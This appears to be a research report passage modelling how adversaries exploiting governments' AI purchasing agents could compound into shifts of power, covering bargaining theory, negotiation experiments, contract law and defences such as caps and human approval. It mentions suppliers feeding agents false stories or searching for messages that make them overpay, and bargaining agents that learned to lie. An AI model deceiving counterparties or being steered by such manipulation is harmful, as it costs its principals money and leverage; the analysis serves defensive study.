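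The table below adds losses to Fearon's model, in which states have no agents for a rival to exploit. Each loss moves a little of the resource from state 2 to state 1, on top of what the two states agree. We assume that state 2 expects each loss to be the last and bargains accordingly. As before, $\delta$ is 0.9 and $c$ is 1.

| | $b=0.5$ | $b=1$ | $b=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B$ | 0.909 | 1 | 1.034 |
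| No losses | Settles at 0.70 | State 1 gains 0.01 per round | Moves away from a tipping point at 0.30 |
| One-off loss of 0.02 | Halves in about 7 rounds | Neither grows nor fades | Doubles in about 20 rounds |
| Steady leak of 0.01 per round | Settles at 0.81 | State 1 gains 0.02 per round | Tipping point drops to about 0.17 |

The column for $b = 0.5$ supports the view that losses from exploitation are bounded. State 2 recovers from a one-off loss without a refund, and without even noticing the loss, because its military strength falls more slowly than its share and it can bargain its way back. Still, an initial loss of 0.02 adds up to about 0.22 over all the rounds, eleven times the original amount. If state 2 instead loses a fixed amount above roughly 0.027 every round, it eventually loses everything even at $b = 0.5$, whereas repeated losses proportional to what it still owns never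 take everything.

With $b = 1.5$, the same loss of 0.02 can change the winner. Suppose state 1 starts at 0.29, just below the tipping point. It has to give up territory round after round, even though it makes the demands. After about 78 rounds it is down to 0.10, where it stays, because state 2 would lose as much by fighting for the rest as the rest is worth. If exploitation first moves 0.02 to state 1, state 1 starts at 0.31 instead and owns everything after about 118 rounds.

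In the first of those 118 rounds, state 1 gains only 0.0003 through bargaining, which would be very hard to notice. If state 2 gets its 0.02 back within 20 rounds, state 1's share drops below the tipping point again and the decline reverses. From the 21st round onwards, returning the 0.02 is no longer enough to reverse the decline. So by the refund test, the transfer is an ordinary loss at first and a shift of power later.

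### How much of this depends on the set-up

The tipping point of 0.30 depends on state 1 making all the demands. If war costs both states the same and $b = 1.5$, neither would rather fight than keep its present share forever when $x$ is between 0.30 and 0.70. Fearon suspects that divisions in this range would last if any change required both states to agree. Under that rule, moving from 0.29 to 0.31 would prevent state 1's decline but would not lead to its victory.

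The result is more general outside the middle zone, where Fearon proves that it holds for any way of bargaining in which both states can always choose to fight, provided that peace lasts and the division keeps moving in one direction. Most starting divisions lead towards a rough balance under defence dominance, while an unequal start under offence dominance leads towards the elimination or near-elimination of the weaker state. A small loss from exploitation is therefore most dangerous to a state already close to the edge of the middle zone, and may have no lasting effect on one well inside it.

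The model's time scale also makes the threat look less urgent. With $\delta = 0.9$, state 2 values a loss 118 rounds away at about four millionths of the same loss today, so by its own standards it has almost no reason to worry. Citizens alive when the loss occurs might give it more weight. How urgent the threat is also depends on whether a round lasts a day or a year.

In Fearon's model, an advantage would compound at about the same speed even if AI agents negotiated thousands of times a day. If each round is a tenth as long and the states are as impatient per year as before, a small advantage takes about 200 rounds to double instead of about 20, which is the same amount of time. State 2 gives up less in each round. But faster bargaining can increase the amount that leaks. If a rival can extract 0.01 in each short round, as much as in each longer one, it takes ten times as much per year.

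### From territory to AI agents

In the model, war happens when bargaining fails. For a ministry and its supplier, the equivalent is ending the relationship, and $p(x)$ measures how well each side would do without the other. Fearon himself suggests a commercial version, in which firms divide a market under the threat of a price war and a firm with a larger share does better in such a war. In these cases, $b$ measures how much a gain today changes the two sides' outside options tomorrow. It quantifies the second of the five conditions for a shift of power, that gains convert into leverage.

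That number probably varies from purchase to purchase. In the radio example, the ministry lost its outside option when the other firm stopped making radios. Losing a little money on each of a hundred earlier contracts might not have changed that option. The slope could be close to zero for most purchases and very steep for the one that drives out the last competitor, so an average would understate the effect of that purchase.

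How much a gain or loss changes a state's bargaining power also depends on what the states are bargaining over. Fearon notes that many scholars think nuclear weapons have given defence the advantage among the major powers. If they are right, a nuclear state that loses money or technology when its AI agents are exploited can still deter an invasion about as well as before. But it could lose leverage over fuel prices or chip exports.

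A more serious difference is that state 2 in Fearon's model understands what it gives up. It concedes because fighting would be worse, and it does so slowly because it knows that conceding weakens it. A principal whose agent is being exploited hasn't weighed these consequences, so caution doesn't slow its losses.

A gain from exploitation can also make the next exploitation more profitable, a kind of compounding that Fearon's model doesn't include. Suppose that each unit state 1 gains lets it extract an extra $k$ units in the next round. The multiplier then rises from $B$ to $B+k$. In the safe case with $b = 0.5$, $B$ is 0.909, so any $k$ above about 0.09 turns a loss that fades into one that grows. For example, a gain of 0.02 would have to bring in at least 0.0018 more in the next round. This threshold depends on the assumed values of $b$ and $\delta$ and is not an estimate for real agents.

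### Loops that could make gains grow

A rival that steals or copies a better AI model can use it in later negotiations. In the negotiations Liang and Xu ran, however, capability affected the total surplus more clearly than how the two sides split it. Flagship models achieved 98.9% of the possible surplus, mid-tier models 96.4% and the weakest group 91.0%. Much of the value a better negotiator adds may therefore go to the other side. The improvement also shrinks, from 5.4 percentage points between the weakest and mid-tier groups to 2.5 between the mid-tier and flagship groups. A stolen model might be more useful for finding new tricks, as GPT-5.2 did in the search by Wang and colleagues.

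Data from past negotiations could help too. If a supplier's agent learns what a ministry cares about, it should be able to give way on terms that matter less to it and hold firm on those it values most. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. Their agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. In some trials, the buyer, the seller or both received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. There were 100 trials for each arrangement.

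The list did not reliably help the agent that had it. When only the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the seller did worse and the buyer did better than when neither side was informed. The seller identified the buyer's priorities early and accurately in its written reasoning, but it tended to give the buyer what it wanted without asking for enough in return. Making agents plan each trade in advance, with something to give and something to ask for, didn't improve the final agreements either.

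This is good evidence that more data does not automatically bring more leverage, at least for the two models tested, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1. Both are older open models, and a newer one may make better use of the information it has. A secret such as a buyer's price ceiling can also be much easier to use than a list of priorities. A supplier that learns the ceiling can simply quote a price close to it, as sellers did in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues.

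A bad deal can also set a precedent. In the bargaining model in Pei's *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025), the last division the players reached without conflict becomes the default for the next round, so a concession can carry over even if it made nobody stronger. Players who foresee this may refuse to concede anything and risk a breakdown. AI agents may be particularly prone to following precedents. Cosentino and colleagues found that final agreements depended much more on the first price proposed than on what the agents actually valued. If the ministry's price of 95 is the first figure in next year's talks, the agent might overpay again. Opening the talks with a fresh quote should be an easy way to prevent this.

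Dependence seems the most dangerous of these loops, because it leaves the victim worse off if they walk away. Sharp and colleagues expect people with fewer alternatives to rely more heavily on agents for tasks they used to do themselves, which exposes them more to poor quality and interruptions. A user who rents an agent over the internet may also have little control over updates or continued access. If a ministry lets its purchasing staff go because an agent has taken over their work, it can't easily take the work back when the agent's supplier raises its charges. Each round of dependence would make the next one harder to refuse. Sharp and colleagues suggest that agents designed to explain their reasoning and build up their users' skills could reduce this reliance. They argue about what is likely and don't measure how fast dependence grows.

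### What could flatten the slope

Some of these loops have a limit, because a seller can't take more than the whole surplus from a buyer that checks its profit. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, sellers already took nearly all of it, so a better model or more data would have gained them almost nothing in the same negotiation. To take more, they would have had to make the buyer's outside option worse. Capability and data should therefore bring diminishing returns within a negotiation, while dependence raises the limit by worsening the buyer's outside option.

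Replacing the agent can stop a loop that relies on one model's weaknesses. If a supplier has spent a year learning which false stories a ministry's agent accepts, much of that work may be useless against a different agent, though it may still help if the new agent runs on a related model. But replacing the agent doesn't recover the ministry's secrets, or bring back a competitor that has closed or staff who have left.

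New competitors can restore an outside option that exploitation has removed. According to Sharp and colleagues, cheap agents could help small firms. These agents would also make it harder for a supplier to stay the only choice in a field such as translation or accounting software. They would help less with radios or minerals, where a new entrant also needs a factory or a mine.

Buyers could also avoid much stronger opponents. Pattison and colleagues mention two proposals for this problem, a basic agent service available to everyone and a system of credentials that lets an agent deal only with others of similar ability, but they don't expect it to be easy to solve. A ministry that needs radios may also have to deal with whoever makes them, however good that firm's agent is.

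### Whether the weaker side fights harder

The economist Jack Hirshleifer built models in which contenders choose how much effort to put into fighting, a choice Fearon's states don't have. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) finds that poorer contenders often improve their position, contrary to the expectation that the strong should grow stronger and the weak weaker. Poorer contenders have good reason to fight harder, so they put relatively more of their resources into the struggle. The richer side gains relative to the poorer one only if conflict is decisive enough, meaning that extra effort brings a large enough increase in success.

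The standard formula for such contests makes "decisive" precise. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, write side A's chance of winning, when neither side has a built-in advantage, as

$$q_A=\frac{g_A^m}{g_A^m+g_B^m},$$

where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the two sides' efforts and $m$ is the decisiveness. If A makes twice as much effort as B, it wins 59% of the time when $m$ is 0.5, 67% when $m$ is 1 and 80% when $m$ is 2. Fearon uses the same kind of curve with shares of the resource in place of efforts, and its slope at an even split is exactly $m$. His offence dominance therefore corresponds closely to Hirshleifer's decisiveness.

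The two models reach similar conclusions through different mechanisms. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) examines when rivals can coexist without a ruler if each divides its resources between production and fighting. Coexistence lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone earns enough to survive. Fearon explains that if fighting is too decisive, both sides want to spend everything on weapons, leaving nothing to divide. In Fearon's own model, the balance breaks down because a concession makes its recipient strong enough to demand another.

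The paradox of power matters for agents because a ministry that loses money to a supplier has more reason to invest in better checks. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* is mainly about how large, rapid shifts of power lead to war, but it makes the related point that a state that loses resources can offset part of the effect by spending more of what remains on arms. We should therefore measure $b$ after the victim has had a chance to respond, because using only the initial loss would make the slope look too steep.

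But a victim can respond only to losses it knows about. In *Project Deal*, most people with the weaker agent were unaware of theirs. A victim that is equally unaware has no reason to fight harder, so the paradox of power offers it little protection.

Contest models also suggest a way to think about agents that believe false stories. Skaperdas and Vaidya extend the formula to lawsuits and lobbying, where each side spends money to persuade a decision-maker. They add one term for the decision-maker's initial bias and another for the advantage that a good procedure gives to the side telling the truth. If both sides make equal effort and the procedure favours neither, a judge who starts out 80% inclined to believe one party decides for that party 80% of the time. To give an honest opponent even odds, the procedure would have to favour the truth by 80 to 20. An agent that trusts suppliers by default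 may be like this judge. Independent quotes and ownership records would then have to favour the truth quite strongly just to cancel the bias.

It also matters whether success depends on the ratio of the two sides' efforts or on the difference between them, a choice that Hirshleifer discussed in an earlier note. Suppose one agent has an ability of 10 and the other 5, and a few years later they have 100 and 95. The stronger agent has lost nearly all of its advantage if the ratio matters, but none of it if the difference matters. A buyer that stays a fixed distance behind would therefore gradually become safe only if the ratio matters. The bargaining experiments so far don't show which is closer to the truth for AI agents.

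### What a measurement would look like

Nobody has measured $b$ for the exploitation of AI agents. The bargaining experiments can't be used to estimate it, because every game starts afresh. Measuring it would require repeated negotiations in which the winner could spend its gains on a better model, more information or a competitor's factory, and a comparison group in which the winner couldn't spend its gains.

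Akerlof, Li and Yeo (2024), in *Ruling the Roost*, ran an experiment of this kind with people. Groups of six players competed in a series of elections, each for a chicken that represented a position of power. The chickens laid eggs, which the players later exchanged for money. In one version, candidates could offer their freshly laid eggs to the voter who decided the election, while in the other they couldn't offer anything.

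When players could use their eggs to buy support, winning a chicken raised their chances in later elections by between 12.8% and 15.8%. On average, the top player in each group won almost half of the chickens, and the bottom player won 2%. When players couldn't buy support with their eggs, winning slightly reduced their later chances, and the top player won 20% of the chickens on average, compared with 13% for the bottom player. The versions differed in whether players could turn gains into future advantage, so the experiment shows fairly clearly that this is what makes gains compound.

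Small differences in skill or style can also grow. In games where players could buy support, women and men won at similar rates in the early rounds, but the ratio of women's wins to men's fell by 37.7% over the whole game. The players didn't know each other's gender, so the gap must have come from differences in how they played. Akerlof and colleagues judge that these differences were quite small. An agent that bargains slightly worse than its opponents could fall behind in the same way if each gain helped secure the next.

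Still, the strongest players didn't take everything, although the theory predicted they would. Players who held at least 80% of the chickens faced an opponent in 87.7% of elections. In about 70% of the cases where one of them fell below that level, the voters had preferred a challenger who offered less. People seem willing to give up a little money to stop someone from becoming too powerful. A purchasing agent that only looks for the lowest price would not do this unless its principal told it to. The players also knew whom to oppose because they could see everyone's offers and votes, while a ministry whose suppliers secretly belong to the same rival would not know this.

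## Whether losses are noticed and reversed in time

A ministry that finds out a supplier is cheating its AI purchasing agent can rewrite the agent's instructions, switch to another model, buy from someone else or go to court. The ability to correct losses is the strongest reason to expect them to stay bounded, because correction can work even when one adversary collects all the gains and knows how to turn them into leverage. But someone has to notice the loss, attribute it to a cause and a beneficiary, stop it, and then recover what the adversary took.

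### How much recovery is enough

In Fearon's model, a gap between two states can grow by a factor $B$ in each round. The model has no recovery in it, so the condition below is our own arithmetic. If the victim recovers a share $r$ of the gap in each period, the gap shrinks only when

$$B(1-r)<1,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad r>1-\frac{1}{B}.$$

In the offence-dominant example, where $B$ was 1.034, $r$ must exceed about 3.3%. If the gap doubled every period, the victim would have to recover more than half of it. If $B$ is below 1, the gap fades even if the victim recovers nothing.

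A threshold of 3.3% looks easy to meet, but it assumes a correction in every period. The gap keeps growing between corrections, so a slower victim has to recover more each time:

| Periods between corrections | Share the victim must recover each time, for $B=1.034$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% |
| 10 | 28% |
| 20 | 49% |
| 50 | 81% |

Passing the threshold also does not close the gap if the losses continue. If the adversary takes a further fixed amount every period and the victim recovers 5% of the gap each time, the gap levels off only at more than 50 times that amount. With 10% recovery, it levels off at about 14 times that amount.

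The effects of weak performance at several steps compound. If a ministry notices 30% of its losses, traces 30% of those to someone, and gets back 30% of what it traces, it recovers 2.7% overall, which is too little even in this slow-growing example.

$r$ is a share of the adversary's advantage, and money may be a small part of that advantage. If a court orders a full refund but the ministry's only other radio supplier has already closed, $r$ could be close to zero.

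### Noticing a loss and finding its cause

A poor bargain looks much like an ordinary one, since the contract still has a price and a delivery date and the goods usually arrive. In *Project Deal*, most people with the weaker agent didn't notice that they were doing worse. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, that agents do well at programming partly because software can check the results, so errors are found quickly. They contrast this with fields such as law, where a qualified person has to judge the work. Negotiation is more like law, because no test shows what price a better negotiator would have got.

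A ministry can still detect overpayment by looking across many contracts. Suppose fair prices for similar goods vary with a standard deviation of 10%, and the ministry knows the fair average. If its agent overpays by 12%, about six contracts give the ministry an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If the agent overpays by 3%, the ministry needs about 87 contracts, which would take almost nine years at ten contracts a year. Large, repeated losses should therefore be noticed fairly quickly wherever someone keeps a good benchmark, which gives an adversary a reason to take a little at a time.

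The ministry may know that its prices are too high without knowing why. The agent may be a weak negotiator, copper may have become more expensive, or a supplier may have learned the ministry's budget. Agents have an advantage over human buyers here because they can keep a full transcript of what each side wrote, which an auditor can search for false claims. But a false claim that a competitor can't deliver looks like ordinary market news until someone checks it, and if a supplier bought a leaked budget outside the negotiation, the transcript won't show it.

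Losses are even harder to attribute when they fall on many principals and each sees only its own deal, as the US grain companies did in 1972. A consumer who loses $2.50 on a lamp has no reason to hire a lawyer, and a million such consumers may never find each other. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

Pattison and colleagues suggest that agents acting for many users could identify shared grievances and coordinate complaints. If a thousand buyers' agents compared what one seller charged, they would notice a small overcharge much sooner than any of the buyers would alone. Users would have to let their agents share what they paid, which would create a new way for that information to leak.

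### Stopping the loss

Once someone has found the cause, stopping the losses is often the easiest step. Wang and colleagues used a short list of written rules to turn most of their targets' losses into small gains. A ministry can also suspend an agent the same afternoon, but it can't always suspend the commitments the agent has already made. If the agent signed a ten-year exclusive contract and is replaced after one year, the ministry still has nine years of payments to make.

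The ministry also cannot take back a leaked secret, even if a court orders the supplier to delete the file. Its best response is usually to make the secret worthless, for example by building enough stock that the March deadline no longer matters, or by finding a second fallback if the supplier has learned who the first one is. Both cost money, and the ministry will do neither unless it knows which secret leaked.

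### What courts reverse

The law generally holds people to the deals their software makes. Under an Ohio statute, which Trellis reproduces, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents agreed to. The UK law firm Cripps advises that users must honour the terms their AI system accepts, even if they never read them, as long as the seller took reasonable steps to disclose them. By default, then, the ministry owes the supplier 95.

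The leading case on whether a court will undo such a deal is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the standing orders on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed those orders, and over the next six days the exchange ran short of offers. Its software then treated two customers trading with borrowed money as unable to cover their loans, and bought the currency Ether for them at the best price available. The cheapest remaining offers came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program was set to charge 10 bitcoin per Ether whenever it had too few market prices to work from. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades for 309 Ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

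Quoine discovered the trades the next day and reversed all of them, but the court held that the reversal was a breach of contract. Quoine's terms described a filled order as irreversible, and nothing in its agreement with B2C2 allowed it to cancel the trades unilaterally.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because the two customers had been mistaken about the price. The majority rejected this for two reasons. First, it held that the customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly, which is a mistake about the circumstances of a contract, not its terms. Second, it found that B2C2 had not known of any mistake. Both sides had used deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, so the court looked at what B2C2's programmer knew from when he wrote the code until the trades took place. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that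 only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. He had chosen the price of 10 mainly to keep the program running and protect the firm if something unexpected happened. Because the contracts were valid, B2C2 had not been unjustly enriched either.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought that anyone who saw the trades would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong, and that the law should let a court set them aside. But he also noted that B2C2's program might have sold the bitcoin on to an innocent buyer, in which case a court could refuse to undo the original trade. Even on his view, recovery depends on acting before the bitcoin is resold.

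The ruling protects a deliberate exploiter less than it first appears to. A supplier that searches for messages that make an agent overpay has designed its system to exploit mistakes, which B2C2's programmer had not. The court also counted knowledge gained after the programming, so the ruling might not protect a supplier that reads the transcripts and lets a dishonest agent carry on. The distinction between terms and circumstances would still hurt the ministry, because its agent knew that the price was 95 and was wrong only about whether the other firm could deliver. The ministry would probably have to prove that the supplier deceived it, not just that its agent was mistaken.

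Staying silent about the other side's mistake is usually not deceit. The court discussed an English case from 2008 in which a company's employee settled a claim for shipping charges after getting a ship's unloading date wrong by 11 days. The other side noticed the mistake and kept quiet, and the settlement stood. If an AI agent misreads the market by itself or haggles badly, its principal has even weaker grounds for complaint.

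*Quoine* does not settle how the law applies to an agent that runs on a language model. These agents are not deterministic in the way the court described, and the trial judge expected the law to develop for programs that could be said to have a mind of their own. If a supplier's agent learned to lie during training, as some bargaining agents have, perhaps no programmer ever thought of the lie.

A template for national legislation, the UN General Assembly's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), does cover such systems. The UN Commission on International Trade Law, or UNCITRAL, drafted it, and countries can choose whether to enact it. Article 7 attributes a system's actions to the person who uses it, even if the outcome was unexpected. Article 8 softens this. It stops the other party from relying on an action if two conditions hold:

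1. The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

Countries can adopt the law without Article 8, and the parties to a contract can agree to exclude it. UNCITRAL explains in its guide to the law that the article covers programming errors and interference by third parties, as well as systems that work as designed. According to views recorded during the drafting, an action is unexpected if it would have led the user to refuse the contract or insist on fundamentally different terms.

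A price 250 times the market rate should meet the first condition, but a price of 95 when a competitor quotes 85 might not, because buyers often overpay by that much. Article 8 therefore seems most useful against very large losses, and much less useful against small ones that an adversary repeats. UNCITRAL also acknowledges that it can be hard to explain or trace what an AI system did, which makes either condition harder to prove.

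Courts already correct some glaring errors without a special rule. In April 2026, a London judge refused to let a UK appliance company use a clear error in a supply contract to win more than £100 million from a Chinese manufacturer (Austin, 2026, *Fridge Camera Buyer Can't Use Contract Mix-Up To Win £100M*).

### Recent rulings on AI systems

Several courts ruled on AI systems in 2025 and 2026, but none of these rulings concerns a bad deal that a purchasing agent made. In the closest case, a US appeals court sided in August 2026 with Perplexity, whose shopping agent Amazon wanted to keep off its site. According to Ballard Spahr (2026), the court found that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's servers, and called the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes". This fits the general rule that a user is responsible for what an agent does, though the court was interpreting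 a computer-crime statute, not contract law.

A German ruling would help people deceived by an AI sales agent. A beauty clinic's chatbot had wrongly described two doctors as specialists. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated the chatbot's answers as the clinic's own conduct, as the law firm HÄRTING explains. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares this with a similar Canadian decision from 2024. If courts apply the same reasoning to negotiations, a supplier could not escape liability by blaming its agent. The German judgment was not yet final in June (Eckert, *Liability for AI*, 2026).

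By contrast, a Chinese court ruled against a user who sued for 9,999 yuan after a chatbot invented a university campus and promised the user 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, Beijing Review (2026) reported. City News Service quotes the court as finding that AI "cannot make legally recognized expressions of intent". Nobody had set that chatbot up to make contracts, so the ruling may not extend to a purchasing agent. If it did, both the ministry and its suppliers could back out of deals they regretted.

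### How long recovery takes

Legal recovery is slow even when the buyer has a strong case. During the Covid pandemic, the UK's health ministry bought 25 million surgical gowns from PPE Medpro. In October 2025, about five years later, the High Court ruled that the gowns did not meet the contract's sterilisation requirements. The ministry had inspected the gowns too late to reject them, but it won damages equal to the full price of about £122 million, according to Solicitors Journal's *High Court finds PPE supplier breached sterility requirements in £122m gown contract*. It lost a further claim for £8.6 million in storage costs. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Secretary of State for Health and Social Care v PPE Medpro* (2025) explains that the ministry had relied on a spreadsheet with few supporting documents and a witness who did not know how it was compiled.

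In another dispute, the same ministry asked for a quick judgment to recover £15.35 million it had paid in advance for gloves ordered in 2020. The court found that the supplier had a real prospect of success and sent the case to a full trial, as Solicitors Journal's *UK Global Healthcare Ltd v Secretary of State for Health* reports.

If each period in the table above lasts three months, a five-year lawsuit takes 20 periods, and the ministry would have to recover about half of the adversary's advantage to stay level. These cases also involved allegedly defective or late goods, and defects and delays are easier to prove than a bad bargain. A supplier based in a hostile state might ignore the judgment.

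Buyers can improve this without waiting for courts or parliaments. In 2025, the European Commission was still weighing its options on automated contracts (Bertuzzi, 2025). The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* describes a joint project with UNCITRAL to draft terms that companies can put in their own contracts. A ministry could reserve the right to cancel within 30 days if the price is more than 10% above an independent benchmark. A valid clause of this kind would have put Quoine in a much better position. Suppliers would probably charge for the added risk, and honest ones would have to wait 30 days to be sure of a sale.

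### Limits on an agent's authority, and what they cost

Since recovery is slow and often partial, it makes sense to limit in advance what an agent can lose. Reid and colleagues' framework helps identify who can impose which limits. An organisation that runs every agent in a system can control all of it. In a shared marketplace, several organisations agree on rules and none controls the whole. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents. A ministry can restrict its own agent in any of these settings, but checks on a supplier's agent depend more on other people as central control weakens. The framework also leaves out failures in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules, so it does not cover a state-backed supplier that joins a marketplace to cheat.

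A spending cap limits the loss on each contract but not the number of contracts, so the ministry also needs a cap on its total business with any one supplier. The total cap works only if the ministry knows which suppliers share an owner. Caps can force the ministry to split orders and lose bulk discounts. If a cap leaks, a seller can quote a price close to it.

Human approval is most valuable for commitments that are hard to undo. A cheap ten-year exclusive contract deserves more attention than an expensive one-off purchase, but a rule based on price would send only the purchase to an official. Approval also takes time, and a supplier with a good offer may sell to someone else in the meantime. An official who approves forty contracts in an eight-hour day has only 12 minutes for each, and Reid and colleagues list oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene among the failures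 they examine. Requiring approval for everything could therefore protect the ministry less than requiring it only for the few contracts that matter most.

Agencies can detect small losses sooner by comparing contract terms. In the earlier example, a ministry with ten contracts a year needed almost nine years to detect a 3% overpayment. Twenty such agencies pooling their records would have 200 contracts a year and could detect it in about five months. The comparison fails if all twenty use the same vulnerable agent and treat their own average as the fair price, because that average would include the overpayment. Pooling also creates a database of every agency's prices and suppliers, which would be valuable to an adversary. Collecting data isn't enough by itself, as the US government's weekly grain reports showed after 1973.

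Using varied models can solve the problem of a shared benchmark. If a ministry sends a random tenth of its purchases to a different model and that model regularly gets lower prices, a supplier may have found a weakness in the main agent. This test costs little. If the second model is a worse negotiator and pays 2% more on average, the ministry's total spending rises by only 0.2%. Running several models throughout the government costs more, since staff must test and repair each one separately and some agencies would have to use a model that isn't the best available.

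All of these limits can also make a buyer turn down good deals, a loss that is harder to see. Suppose the ministry receives 1,000 offers for radios, and 20 of them are manipulative. Accepting a manipulative offer would leave it 10 worse off than buying at the competing quote of 85. The other 980 offers are honest ones at 72.5, and accepting one would leave it 12.5 better off. A filter catches 90% of the manipulative offers and wrongly blocks 5% of the honest ones, and the ministry buys at 85 whenever the filter blocks an offer. It saves 180 on the 18 bad deals it avoids and loses about 612 on the 49 good deals it misses. The filter saves money overall only if it blocks fewer than about 1.5% of honest offers. The agents that Wang and colleagues repaired may have lost good deals in the same way.

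The calculation changes if one of those 20 offers would drive the competing radio maker out of business. The ministry would then pay 80 instead of 72.5 for every later batch. Blocking that one deal would save 7,500 over the next 1,000 batches, many times what the filter costs. A ministry should therefore be most suspicious of contracts that could remove a fallback, tie the ministry to one supplier or reveal a secret, and can let its agent haggle fairly freely over the rest.

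## Whether theft and espionage have shifted power between states

States have stolen money, designs and secrets from one another for decades without going to war over it. Nobody has measured whether losses through AI agents accumulate enough to shift power, so these thefts are the closest available evidence. They are an imperfect match because the thieves mostly broke into computers or recruited insiders, and there is no public case of a state obtaining anything by bargaining with another government's AI agent. These thefts still show what can happen after a loss, including whether the thief can turn what it took into leverage and whether the victim gets it back.

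### The case that small gains accumulate

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022) that states can make strategic gains through continuous campaigns in which no single operation comes close to an act of war. Networks keep nearly all states in constant contact, and software always has flaws to exploit. Threatening to punish an attacker, as nuclear deterrence does, works poorly when the attacks never stop. In their view, a state has to keep the initiative by fixing its own weaknesses before others find them and by exploiting the weaknesses of other states.

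The typical move has been called a cyber fait accompli. One state takes a limited gain and keeps it because the victim doesn't notice, can't respond or decides that responding isn't worth the trouble. The thief makes no threat and asks for no concession. This resembles the salami tactics in Fearon's model, except that the victim may not know what it has lost. For example, a ministry may not know that its AI purchasing agent has signed a bad contract.

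Whether such gains accumulate depends on how quickly they go stale. The theory has no equations, but a simple one helps. Suppose a campaign brings in gains worth $g$ every year, and a share $d$ of everything the thief holds loses its value each year. The total then levels off at

$$\frac{g}{d}.$$

Suppose a thief gains the same amount, $g$, each year, and a fraction $d$ of what it holds goes stale each year. If half goes stale, the thief never holds more than two years' worth of gains. If only 5% does, the total approaches 20 years' worth. If the thief can also use what it holds to steal more, adding $k$ per year for each unit held, the limit rises from $g/d$ to $g/(d-k)$, and the total grows without limit once $k$ reaches $d$.

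Stolen personal histories stay useful much longer than stolen passwords, which victims can change. The histories can also expose intelligence officers, whose anonymity no payment can restore. Evenimentul Zilei's *FBI acuză China comunistă de spionaj asupra tehnologiei AI* describes the 2015 theft from the Office of Personnel Management of about 20 million personal files on US government workers and their families. US officials blamed China. The Washington Post reported that the CIA then withdrew some officers from the embassy in Beijing as a precaution, because the files could help China identify them.

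Two of the three people who proposed the theory have worked at US Cyber Command, whose policy of "persistent engagement" rests on the same reasoning. A bigger problem is that the theory is hard to test, because it predicts a gradual change in power, and many other things also change a state's power over ten years.

### Speed, intensity and control

Lennart Maschmeyer is more sceptical in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). He treats cyber operations as a form of subversion, in which an attacker makes someone else's system work against its owner. This takes fewer resources and carries less risk than using force, but the attacker has to find a flaw, learn how the system behaves and stay hidden. The attacker also wants to act quickly, cause a large effect and keep control of what happens, and Maschmeyer argues that improving any one of these tends to worsen the other two.

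He tests this on five major disruptive operations against Ukraine. In December 2015, after months of preparation, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people, but engineers restored it within hours. The NotPetya attack of 2017 did far more damage, but its makers couldn't contain it, and it spread worldwide, hitting companies in Russia too. Maschmeyer finds that the trilemma limited the strategic value of all five operations.

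Statistical studies point to the same conclusion. *Invisible Digital Front* (Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov, 2019) compared the timing of cyber attacks and fighting in Ukraine between 2014 and 2016 and found that the attacks had no clear effect on battlefield events. *Cyber Strategy* (Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness, 2018) found that cyber operations between rival states rarely produced concessions, and that those that did usually came with other kinds of pressure.

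These studies test whether an attack made the victim behave differently, but theft can succeed without changing the victim's behavior. So the findings are strong evidence against cyber attacks as a means of coercion, but much weaker evidence against theft as a source of strength, which is what Fischerkeller and colleagues have in mind.

The trilemma still applies to theft in one respect, because large thefts attract attention. Likewise, when a supplier exploits a purchasing agent, large overpayments are much easier to detect than small ones. The supplier can take a lot quickly or stay hidden for a long time, but it would struggle to do both.

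### North Korea's stolen cryptocurrency

North Korea is the clearest case of a state turning other people's losses into military resources. International sanctions cut it off from most trade and banking, so it is short of foreign currency to buy things abroad.

A United Nations panel of experts reported in March 2024 that it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean attacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate that month. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, then set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the panel's work. The new team has no Russian or Chinese members, so it can agree on findings more easily, but it also lacks the members most likely to challenge them.

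The largest thefts came later. In February 2025, hackers stole $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor. In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, probably the biggest cryptocurrency theft in history, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). The FBI blamed the same group two days later. One of the estimates in the table comes from Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments.

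| Period | Estimated North Korean theft | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2023 | about $3 billion | UN panel (suspected cases) |
| 2024 | about $1.2 billion | Monitoring team |
| January to September 2025 | about $1.65 billion | Monitoring team |
| January to early October 2025 | more than $2 billion | Elliptic |
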